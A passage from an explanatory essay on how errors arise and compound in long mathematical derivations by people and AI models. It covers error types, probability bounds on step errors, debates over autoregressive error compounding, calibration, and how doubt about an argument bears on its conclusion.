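# Errors in long derivations by people and AI models, and how far to trust the conclusions

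## What counts as an error in a derivation

A derivation is a sequence of steps leading to a conclusion, in which each step should follow from premises or earlier steps. Mathematical proofs are the purest examples, and some are too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of machine-checkable code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who build and use the checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers by one of its AI models because of one wrong sign, a day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

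Length alone, then, does not settle how far to trust a conclusion, since the 17 million lines stand and the three much shorter papers do not. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a third case from the same autumn, a 940-page draft proof of a broader form of the hypothesis that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Although Alessandro Masullo wrote the draft without AI, several readers using AI models had reported problems in it about eight hours later.

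A simple derivation might start from the premise 3x + 5 = 20. The first step subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15. The second divides by 3 to get the conclusion, x = 5. In research, many premises never appear on the page, such as standard definitions and theorems from other people's papers, and an error in any premise carries over to whatever depends on it. Two of the three OpenAI papers failed because they used a construction that the wrong sign had invalidated.

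The number of steps in a derivation depends on how finely someone divides it. A teacher might go from 3x + 5 = 20 to x = 5 in one line, and a specialist might write "clearly" in place of algebra that would take anyone else a page. An error rate per step therefore means little unless we know what counted as a step.

### Four kinds of error

Mathematicians use the word "error" for mistakes that differ greatly in seriousness. The least serious is the typo. Suppose somebody solves 2x + 6 = 14 by writing "2x = 9, so x = 4". The 9 should be an 8, because the equation before it and the answer after it both require one, and the answer is right.

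Now suppose the equation is 2x − 6 = 14 and the solver again writes "2x = 8, so x = 4". The solver has subtracted 6 instead of adding it. Only one sign is wrong, but everything after it has to change, and the correct answer is 10. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, distinguishes these cases in a benchmark that tests whether models can find defects in mathematics papers. Even a one-symbol slip counts there as a typo only if a suitably prepared reader could work out the one possible correction from the paper itself, without repairing an argument or weakening a claim.

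The computer scientist Leslie Lamport used a different test in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). He defined an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. By that standard, a wrong symbol is a typo if the author mistyped it and an error if it came from faulty reasoning. Lamport concedes that this makes the count subjective. The test in *K2-Horizon* seems better for most purposes, since it requires only the paper and a competent reader, and it works just as well when the author is a machine.

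A repairable gap is a missing or poorly supported step that someone can supply without changing the rest of the argument. For example, this proof that x² − x is even for every whole number x omits the odd numbers: "If x is even, then x² and x are both even, so their difference is even." One more sentence would complete it, stating that the square of an odd number is odd and the difference of two odd numbers is even. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written proofs, has a category for such gaps called "incomplete argument", which covers proofs that omit a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or that stop before reaching their conclusion.

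Some repairs replace a wrong line instead of adding a missing one. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study that used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, describes a proof that treated the size of a sum as equal to the sum of the sizes, when it is only guaranteed to be no larger. The proof also dropped an absolute value. It works once both lines are corrected. Most of the issues the model detected in that study were fairly minor and did not affect the papers' main conclusions, so a large count of errors without a breakdown by kind does not by itself show that a paper's conclusions are wrong.

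A proof with a significant gap is flawed until somebody fills the gap, because nobody can safely call a gap repairable before then. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and it had a gap. He and Richard Taylor closed it in 1994, as *the future of mathematics* (2020) recounts. In the months between, nobody could have said with confidence that the gap was repairable.

Other flawed proofs of true theorems are harder to fix. Consider this proof that x = 3 is a solution of x² − 2x = 3: "Rewrite the equation as x(x − 2) = 3. If a product equals 3, one of its factors must equal 3. So x = 3 is a solution." The claim is true, since 9 − 6 = 3, but the proof doesn't establish it, because the second sentence applies to 3 a rule that holds only for zero. No small correction will fix this, so the claim needs a new proof, and the simplest is to substitute 3 for x in the equation.

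A false theorem is a published claim that is untrue as stated. The bad rule about products leads to one. If one of the factors must equal 3, then x − 2 = 3 is also possible, and the same reasoning gives the "theorem" that x = 5 solves the equation. It does not, because 25 − 10 is 15, not 3. The same mistaken step can therefore lead to a true conclusion or a false one, so a reader who has found the mistake still does not know whether the author's conclusion is true.

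False theorems in the research literature are often close to true ones. The collection in *K2-Horizon* includes one about a numerical method that advances in steps of size h. The theorem states that a certain error is of order h⁴, so halving h would cut the error about sixteenfold. Expanding the formula gives only order h³, so halving h cuts the error about eightfold. Changing one exponent corrects the theorem, but the mistake is not a typo, because the corrected claim is weaker. Another paper in the collection states that a formula is exact when it holds only in the limit as some quantity grows without bound.

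The few counts that exist show the difference between a flawed proof and a false theorem. Lamport went through 84 reviews of published papers written by the algebraist George Bergman and judged that 28 of the reviews reported errors. Of those 28, 11 reported an incorrect result. In the other 17, Bergman faulted the proof without showing that the theorem was false. When someone first finds a flaw in a proof, they usually don't know whether the theorem is false, so the chance that the proof is wrong and the chance that the theorem is wrong need separate estimates.

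All four kinds are defined by what still holds despite the mistake. *AdvancedMathBench* sorts mistakes by what went wrong. In one of its examples, a model states a falsehood about an algebraic object. In another, a model reads the wrong row when computing a probability, which also makes an average, a covariance and a correlation wrong. An arithmetic slip can be harmless or fatal, depending on how later steps use it.

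### Who writes derivations and who checks them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This intermediate text is called its reasoning trace, and for a hard problem it can be far longer than the answer.

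A model's reasoning trace is more like rough working than a proof. Given x² − 2x = 3, a model might try x = 5, substitute it, get 15, and reject it, then move the 3 across to obtain (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0 and the correct solutions 3 and −1. The conclusion does not depend on the wrong guess. Counting every false line in a trace would therefore overstate how often the derivation fails, so a wrong step should count only if the answer depends on it.

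Whether a derivation is marked wrong also depends on whether the grader reads the proof or only the final answer. If a model uses the bad rule about products and reports that 3 is a solution, a grader who checks only the final answer will mark it right despite the error in the proof. Accuracy on final answers can therefore be much higher than accuracy on proofs.

People have mostly relied on referees to catch such errors. A referee is a specialist, normally unpaid and anonymous, whom a journal's editor asks to assess a submitted paper. Referees judge whether the result is new and interesting enough for the journal, and whether the argument convinces them. Practice varies, but a typical referee follows the main line of the proof and closely checks the steps that seem risky, while taking routine calculations and cited theorems largely on trust. Acceptance by a journal is some evidence that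 a proof is sound, but it does not guarantee that anybody has checked every line. The papers in which Bergman found errors had all been published.

A proof assistant is a program that checks every line of a proof. The author has to write the proof in a formal language, a notation strict enough for a machine to decide whether each step obeys the rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Taylor likes it for Mathlib, a shared library of over two million lines of formally verified mathematics that new proofs can draw on. A small core of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check of each step. Lean would not accept the proof about x² − x until a person or an automatic search routine supplied the odd case.

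The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement, which is the version of the theorem that someone has written in the formal language. That version may not match what the author had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean looks right to a casual reader, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it will pass. Accidentally making the statement too easy is more dangerous, because it can then have a valid proof.

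### Confidence and calibration

Checking a derivation changes how confident one should be in its conclusion. A person or model is calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Researchers can ask a language model for the probability that its answer is right, which is called its stated confidence. The model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy.

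Expected calibration error, often shortened to ECE, condenses the mismatch into one number. One groups the answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignoring its direction, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In symbols, with N answers in all and n of them in a given group,

ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

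Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them it states 90% confidence and gets four right, so its accuracy there is 80% and the gap is 10 points. On the other five it states 50% and gets three right, for an accuracy of 60% and again a gap of 10 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, or 10 percentage points. The model's average confidence over all ten is 70%, and it got seven right. Judged by the overall averages it looks perfect. The grouping brings out that it was too sure in one place and not sure enough in another. (Ten answers are far too few for a real measurement: in a group of five, one more correct answer moves the accuracy by 20 points.)

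A model can have a low ECE and still be overconfident on long derivations. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of short and long problems, gets 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones right, and states 70% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one confidence group with 70% accuracy, so its ECE is zero, even though it is 20 points overconfident on the long derivations. Detecting this requires grouping the answers by derivation length as well as by confidence.

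We need to establish three things about long derivations: how often they fail when people or models write them, how confidence in a conclusion should depend on the argument's length and the checking it has had, and whether current reasoning models adjust their confidence in that way. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because mistakes there can be shown beyond dispute. For example, substituting 5 for x in x² − 2x = 3 gives 15 on the left side, so 5 is not a solution.

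## How step errors combine along a chain

Suppose a derivation has three steps and its conclusion needs all of them. The chance that everything is right is the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first is, times the chance that the third is right given that the first two are. Longer derivations follow the same pattern. Write eₖ for the per-step error rate of step k, meaning the probability that step k is wrong when every earlier step is right. Then for n steps,

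P(all steps right) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ).

This product rule does not require the steps to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the rule in this form in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* to work out how accurate each stored result must be for a language model to build on it.

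If every step has the same error rate e, the product becomes (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that a hundred steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to fail than succeed. In general, the chance of success halves about every 0.69/e steps.

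The formula can also be solved for the error rate per step. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, that rate must be no more than 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n). For 1,000 steps and 95% reliability, the limit is about 0.00005, or one error in 20,000 steps. A derivation ten times as long needs an error rate per step about ten times lower to be equally reliable.

### A bound that needs no independence

There is a cruder rule that is often easier to use. If a derivation contains an error, exactly one step is the first wrong one. The chance that this is step k equals eₖ times the chance that all earlier steps were right, so it cannot exceed eₖ. Adding up over all the steps gives

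P(at least one step wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

When the total is small, the bound is close to the exact chance of an error. A thousand steps with a 0.005% chance of error each have a total of 5%, and the exact chance of at least one error is 4.9%. For a hundred steps at 1% each, the exact chance is 63%, but the total is 100%, which is useless as a bound because no probability can be higher.

The philosophers Adams and Levine state the same rule for premises, that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. They mention the lottery paradox as a case where having many premises is essential. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, "Ticket 1 will lose" has only a 0.1% chance of being false, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. Together the claims imply that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.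 The premises' uncertainties add up to 100%, which is exactly the conclusion's uncertainty. Multiplying 99.9% by itself a thousand times would have given the conclusion a 37% chance of being true.

The multiplication goes wrong because 0.1% is each claim's overall error rate, and the product rule needs the error rate given that the earlier claims are true. Once 999 tickets have lost, the last one is certain to win. For a real derivation, people can usually estimate only the overall rates. Adding them always gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one error, but multiplying the chances of being correct requires the errors to be independent.

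### When the curve is not exponential

The exponential follows from the product rule only if the error rate is the same at every step and every error makes the conclusion wrong. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) also lists independence as an assumption, but this is unnecessary if the error rate is constant given that all earlier steps are correct. The table gives the chance of a correct conclusion under five sets of assumptions. The rates are invented to make the patterns easy to compare.

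| Assumptions | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% error rate and any error is fatal | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% chance of misreading the definition, no other risk | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Three hard steps at 5%, the rest at one in a million | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% error rate, and each later step has a 10% chance of repairing the damage | 94% | 91% | 91% |
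| Two independent arguments for every step, each with a 1% error rate | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Misreading a definition is a common-cause error, a single mistake that spoils many steps at once. If a derivation has a 10% chance of such a misreading and no other risk, it is right 90% of the time, whether it has ten steps or a million. But someone who sampled individual steps from many such derivations would find a tenth of them wrong, and putting that 10% into the exponential formula would give a hundred-step derivation only a 0.003% chance of being right. If ordinary step errors can occur as well, the chance of being right falls exponentially with length as usual, but is a tenth lower at every length. A common cause can also affect several derivations, as when OpenAI's single sign error invalidated papers that had borrowed the faulty construction.

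When some steps are much harder than others, the chance of success no longer falls smoothly. It drops at each hard step and barely changes in between. In the example with three hard steps, a referee who perfectly checked all 997 routine steps of the longest derivation would raise its chance of being right by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The average error rate over those 1,000 steps is about 0.00015, and putting that average into the exponential formula gives the correct 86%. But the same average gives the wrong answer for other lengths. If the derivation had another 1,000 routine steps, the true figure would still be 86%, but the formula would give 74%.

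With self-correction, the curve falls at first and then levels off. Miranda proposes a model in which a derivation is either on track or off track and can move between the two. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and comes back with probability r, its chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e). With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%. If r is also 1%, it is only 50%. The model optimistically treats all errors as equally repairable. If one error in ten is of a kind the author never notices, those errors alone still produce an exponential decline at a tenth of the original rate, and over a long enough derivation they become the main cause of failure. Liu and colleagues treat repair more cautiously. Their guarantee counts only runs in which every accepted step was right, so runs that recover from an error could raise the actual success rate above it.

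Redundant routes let a conclusion survive a broken step. If two independent arguments support each step, and each fails 1% of the time, both fail only once in 10,000 times. The chance that the whole chain is right still falls exponentially with its length, but a hundred times more slowly. Redundancy helps more when it is built into each step than when the whole proof is duplicated. Two complete and independent hundred-step proofs of the same theorem, each with a 37% chance of being right, leave a 60% chance that at least one is. The same 200 steps arranged as two arguments for each of a hundred intermediate results give 99%, because a failed argument matters only if the other argument for the same result also fails.

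Viteri and DeDeo argue that real mathematical proofs have some of this structure. Any single path of argument between two claims loses force exponentially with its length, but the number of distinct paths grows. In their model of belief, which combines deduction with reasoning back from consequences to likely explanations, confidence can jump abruptly from uncertainty to near certainty. The model describes how people become convinced, but the jump is warranted only to the extent that the paths fail independently, which they don't if they all use the same misread definition.

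### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun uses the exponential formula to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they choose each token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the text so far, including their own output. LeCun reasons that if each new token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so long answers are almost certain to go wrong. He was still making this argument in September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he described the problem on his slides as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

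Better training lowers e, but halving it only doubles the length at which a given share of answers are still correct. LeCun would prefer a system that plans its answer abstractly before putting it into words. The weak point of his argument is that it assumes errors are independent. He calls this "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, but still describes the drift as exponential.

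The assumption that errors are fatal seems weaker still, though *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats the common claim that a model cannot itself roll back an early mistake. An ordinary language model cannot delete a token, but it can write that the previous line was wrong and redo it, and the conclusion then rests on the corrected line. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* likewise argued that a model that reasons step by step can reach a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

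Another commenter there, Razied, had a better version of LeCun's argument that doesn't assume errors are independent. A model trained on human writing is fitted to contexts that look like human writing. Once it makes a mistake no person would make, its context no longer resembles what it was trained on, and it tends to continue as if the mistake were true. In a chess game, it might write that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then base every later move on the wrong position. When Razied tried chess with GPT-4, it played sensibly for about 30 moves, then lost track of where the pieces were and suggested three moves, all of them illegal.

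Razied also thought that a model trained on many examples of its own mistakes and their corrections would stay coherent, but that nobody would ever assemble enough of them. Developers have since avoided the need to assemble them by training reasoning models partly on the models' own attempts. They reward attempts that end in a right answer, which gives the models practice in recovering from their own errors. This weakens the prediction that drift is inevitable, but it doesn't establish how often a model recovers in a derivation of a given length.

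Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. They divide an answer's n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_non approaches zero as context builds up. A wrong key token commits the model to a wrong path, and the tokens after it fit that path, so the result is fluent and wrong. Errors therefore cluster, much as they do after a misread definition.

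How fast the success rate falls depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with n, the length of the answer. An answer of 10,000 tokens might have a 1% error rate on key tokens and no errors on the others. If k grows as the square root of n, the answer has 100 key tokens and is correct 37% of the time. If k grows as the natural logarithm of n, it has about nine and is correct 91% of the time. If k stops growing at ten, the success rate stays at 90% however long the answer gets.

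The evidence for key tokens doesn't establish any of these patterns. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, and describe the share as small and stable. A stable share means that k grows in proportion to n. In the example there would be 900 key tokens, success would be about 0.01%, and the decline would still be exponential, only slower than if every token carried the risk. They present slower growth in k as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. In a long essay on one theme, the writer plausibly makes the main commitments early. That is less likely in a long proof, because each new lemma (an intermediate result that later steps use) brings new decisions.

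So the dispute is about whether every stretch of a derivation carries some minimum risk. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that the chance of success falls at least exponentially with length if the chance of a fatal error never drops below a fixed level and later text never undoes earlier errors. If successive decisions instead carried risks of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the sum bound would limit the total risk to 10%, and the derivation would have at least a 90% chance of being right at any length. LeCun's formula assumes a minimum risk, since e is the same for every token.

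### Overloaded steps and growing errors

Error rates can also rise because there is more to deal with at each step. In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) study questions that need several lookups, or hops, each using the result of the last. For example, a question might require finding who wrote a certain novel, then a film that person directed, then the birth date of the film's star. The model has to find each fact in supplied documents full of similar but irrelevant material.

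Their bound compares two quantities measured in bits. One is β, the information the answer demands, and the other is C, the information that the model's output can carry in a single pass. If all the possible answers are about equally likely,

accuracy ≤ (C + 1)/β whenever β is greater than C + 1.

When C is 200, perfect accuracy is possible until β reaches 201. When β is 402, accuracy can be at most 50%. Wan and colleagues call this the accuracy cliff. To relate the cliff to chain length, they assume that β grows in proportion to document length and that each additional hop multiplies β by a constant factor.

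The theorem defines β as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the documents are given. If the documents settle the answer, as they should in a test with one right answer, that uncertainty is zero and the bound permits a score of 100%. Wan and colleagues fit their results with a curve in which β, its growth and C are adjustable. The curve describes the scores fairly well, but that doesn't prove that a ceiling exists.

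The scores are evidence against a constant error rate per step. On four-hop questions, the model Qwen3-14B, prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.98 out of 1 with documents of 500 tokens and 0.09 with documents of 10,000. The number of hops was the same, so each hop must have become much more error-prone when the model had more text to search. Splitting the questions into single hops and discarding the old reasoning after each one raised the average score on two- to four-hop questions from 0.73 to 0.86.

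The discussion so far treats each step as either right or wrong. In numerical work an error also has a size, which can change as later steps use the faulty result. An ancient method for finding the square root of 2 starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1.5, this gives 1.41667 and then 1.414216. If someone mistakenly copies 1.5 again in place of 1.41667, the next two results are 1.41667 and 1.414216, so the mistake only adds one step. Repeated squaring, by contrast, can make an error grow. Starting from 1.001 instead of 1, ten squarings give about 2.78 instead of 1.

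Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, turn this contrast into a general bound. In a simplified version, each step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor a. After T steps the total is

ε × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹).

Suppose each step multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds a new error of ε. If a is 2, the total error after ten steps is 1,023ε. If a is 1, the errors add up to 10ε. If a is ½, the total stays below 2ε for a chain of any length. In the full version of the model, a step can depend on any earlier step, so Li and colleagues add up the amplification along every path from an error to the final result. Each link has a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. They measure the link's amplification by the largest factor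 by which this matrix can stretch a change. Errors can grow exponentially when these factors exceed one, and they die out when the products of the factors along the paths shrink quickly enough.

For two kinds of equation-fitting task, Li and colleagues prove that training can bring a small network into the range where errors die out. But in language models with one to two billion parameters, errors on graph problems such as finding shortest paths grew markedly over one to six steps. The bound rose with them but greatly overestimated the actual gap, by a factor of about eight for one model and between 100,000 and a million for two others. The bound is a worst-case result, tested on short chains and small models, so it explains how errors can explode but doesn't show that they do in the long derivations of current reasoning models.

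A false lemma in a proof has no size for later steps to amplify, but the damage it does still depends on how much later work relies on it. A mistake in a lemma used once may invalidate one corollary, while a mistake in the main definition can invalidate every result. Majumdar makes a similar distinction. Errors stay local in outputs whose parts depend mainly on their neighbours, as in much computer code, but spread through outputs in which every part depends on every other.

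### Why pages and tokens are poor measures of risk

In these formulas, n is the number of steps that can break the conclusion, which page and token counts measure poorly. Splitting one step with a 1% error rate into ten with 0.1% each makes a proof longer but leaves the risk almost unchanged. If the smaller steps have error rates below 0.1%, the longer proof is safer. When Li and colleagues trained models on fewer, larger steps, amplification fell by factors of 92 and 181 on two tasks, but the error at each step rose, and an intermediate number of steps worked best.

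Many tokens carry no risk. Majumdar notes that if we judge text by its meaning, a synonym or a paraphrase doesn't move it further from the correct answer. In a reasoning trace, many more tokens belong to abandoned attempts that the answer doesn't use, and others belong to checks. A model that substitutes its solution back into the equation writes a longer trace but, if the check is good, is more likely to be right.

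Some value of e will always make the exponential formula fit at one length. If a model's 10,000-token answers are right 90% of the time, e must be about one error per 100,000 tokens. That figure is useful only if it also predicts success at 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. There is little reason to expect this, because the extra tokens might be new lemmas, routine algebra or checks of earlier steps.

The total of the step error rates is a better measure of a derivation's risk than its length, counting only steps that the conclusion depends on and that no other argument supports. Suppose a 200-page proof is routine calculation except for three new lemmas, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, while a ten-page proof needs ten such lemmas. If nothing else can fail, the long proof has about an 86% chance of being right and the short one about 60%.

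## From doubt about an argument to doubt about its conclusion

A proof with a 10% chance of a fatal error usually leaves its theorem with less than a 10% chance of being false, because some flawed proofs have true conclusions. How much less depends on how plausible the theorem would be without the proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that combines the two. Write X for the conclusion and A for the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and every step is valid. Then

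P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A sound proof guarantees its conclusion, so for proofs P(X given A) is 1, and the theorem is at least as likely to be true as the proof is to be sound. If a proof has a 90% chance of being sound, and the theorem would have an 80% chance of being true even if the proof failed, the theorem's overall chance of being true is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%. If the theorem is surprising and would have only a 5% chance of being true if the proof failed, its overall chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%.

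Ord and colleagues wrote for people who assess very unlikely disasters. If a safety report puts some risk at one in a billion, that figure depends on the report's reasoning being sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

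One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which addressed the worry that collisions might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The analysis needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. With a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, over a million times the risk in question.

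That comparison is a good reason to distrust the two-in-a-billion figure, but it doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. The danger also depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what that chance is. If it were one in a million, the extra risk would be only three in a billion. A flaw in the argument did turn up after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to notice if they had. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this, the reassuring conclusion survived, and their estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

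Line-by-line checking would not have found that flaw. Ord and colleagues therefore split soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model of the situation and correct calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the theory, but their model omitted an important contribution from lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Pure mathematics has a similar problem when every step is valid but the author has misread a definition.

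### When a surprising conclusion counts against the proof

The 90% figure for the surprising theorem above depends on assuming that its proof is as trustworthy as the proof of the expected one. It is usually less trustworthy, because a surprising conclusion is evidence of a mistake.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conjectures are true, and that people find convincing proofs for half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That gives 50 convincing proofs of true conjectures and 495 of false ones, so a conjecture with a convincing proof has a 50 in 545 chance of being true, or about 9%. If 80% of the conjectures were true, the same rates would give 4,000 convincing proofs of true conjectures and 100 of false ones, and a conjecture with a convincing proof would have about a 98% chance of being true.

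The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after seeing the proof = odds before × (rate of convincing proofs if true / rate if false).

Here the proof multiplies the odds by ten in both cases. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, or about 9%, so the conclusion is still probably false. The answer depends heavily on the prior, which people rarely know precisely. A prior of 5% instead of 1% would have led to 34%.

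The two calculations have to agree. A sound proof guarantees its conclusion, so if the conclusion has a 9% chance of being true, its proof cannot have a 90% chance of being sound. Any estimate of P(A) must therefore account for how surprising the conclusion is. An author's usual success rate is not a suitable estimate if the author usually proves results that everybody expected.

Better checking can overcome a low prior. Suppose a check passes all 50 convincing proofs of true conjectures but only one in a hundred of the convincing proofs of false ones. About five proofs of false conjectures remain, and the chance that a conjecture with a surviving proof is true rises from 9% to 91%. For the conjectures that were 80% likely from the start, the same check would raise that chance only from 98% to nearly 100%.

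### Hume's regress

An estimate of the chance that an argument is sound can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues apply this to their own paper by supposing, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand. The estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is between the report's figure and the one in a million their method gives.

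In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume argued that such reviews can only weaken belief. He starts from the fact that people make mistakes in applying the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. A mathematician who has just discovered a proof should therefore regard the result as merely probable. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, and grows further when his friends approve of it and the learned world applauds. Hume adds that merchants don't rely on the certainty of numbers in long accounts either. They structure their books so that the total is more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would make it.

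Hume then argues that a person who reaches a conclusion should adjust their confidence in it for how often their reasoning has failed in the past. But the adjustment is another judgment by the same fallible mind, so it needs its own adjustment, which starts an endless regress. He says each review weakens the original belief, even if it favours the judgment under review. He concludes that, since no finite quantity can survive endless reductions, reason left to itself would bring "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

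Hume didn't think anyone actually ends up there. After the first or second review, the mental effort becomes forced and unnatural, and further doubts lose their influence. He took this to show that belief depends more on feeling and habit than on reasoning. Philosophers have been critical of the argument. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, David Stove called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

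One flaw in Hume's argument is arithmetical, because endless reductions don't drive confidence to zero if they shrink fast enough. If the first review leaves 90% of the original confidence, the second 99% of the remainder, the third 99.9% and so on, confidence never falls below 89% of its original level. It would fall toward zero if every review removed 1% of what was left. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) observe in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that Hume gives no reason to expect the reductions to stay that large.

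Multiplying is also the wrong calculation because it leaves out the second term of the formula, the chance that a judgment is right even though something went wrong in reaching it. Suppose a conclusion has a 90% chance of being true if the reasoning behind it was good and a 60% chance if it was bad. The same figures apply at every level, so the reasoning has a 90% chance of being good if the review of it was good and a 60% chance if the review was bad. Taking the reasoning on trust gives the conclusion a 90% chance of being true. With one level of review, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 87%. It is 86.1% with two levels and 85.8% with three, and it approaches 85.7% as more are added. Repeatedly multiplying by 0.9 would instead give 81%, 73% and 66%, and the result would keep falling toward zero.

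Doubt about one's reasoning can also raise confidence. In one of Roush and colleagues' examples, someone is 90% confident of a claim, then decides there is a 20% chance that they reasoned badly, in which case the claim deserves only 60%. Their confidence should drop to 84%. In another, someone starts at 80%, then decides there is a 30% chance that they reasoned too cautiously, in which case the claim deserves 95%. Their confidence should rise to about 85%. Whether confidence should fall or rise depends on the person's track record, not just on the fact that people make mistakes.

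Roush and colleagues show that a principle someone might use to defend Hume counts against him: we should always trust a fallible judgment a little less. The first review lowered confidence in the conclusion, so if the second review makes us trust the first one less, we should restore some of the lost confidence.

Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, makes what he considers a more fundamental objection, that reason does not oblige anyone to keep going in this way. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume by arguing that he was describing how conviction passes along a chain of ideas in the mind, not probability in the modern sense of a number attached to a proposition. That reading may well be fairer to Hume, but it makes the regress less relevant to how much confidence a long proof deserves. Hume's first correction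 is still needed, since a reasoner's record is evidence about their latest conclusion. Later corrections help only if they bring in new information, such as evidence that the record came from much easier problems.

### How readers become certain of long proofs

Hume's mathematician gains confidence with each reading, although the product rule suggests that nobody should believe a proof with thousands of fallible steps. Viteri and DeDeo (2022), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, try to explain this discrepancy using real proofs and a simulated reader.

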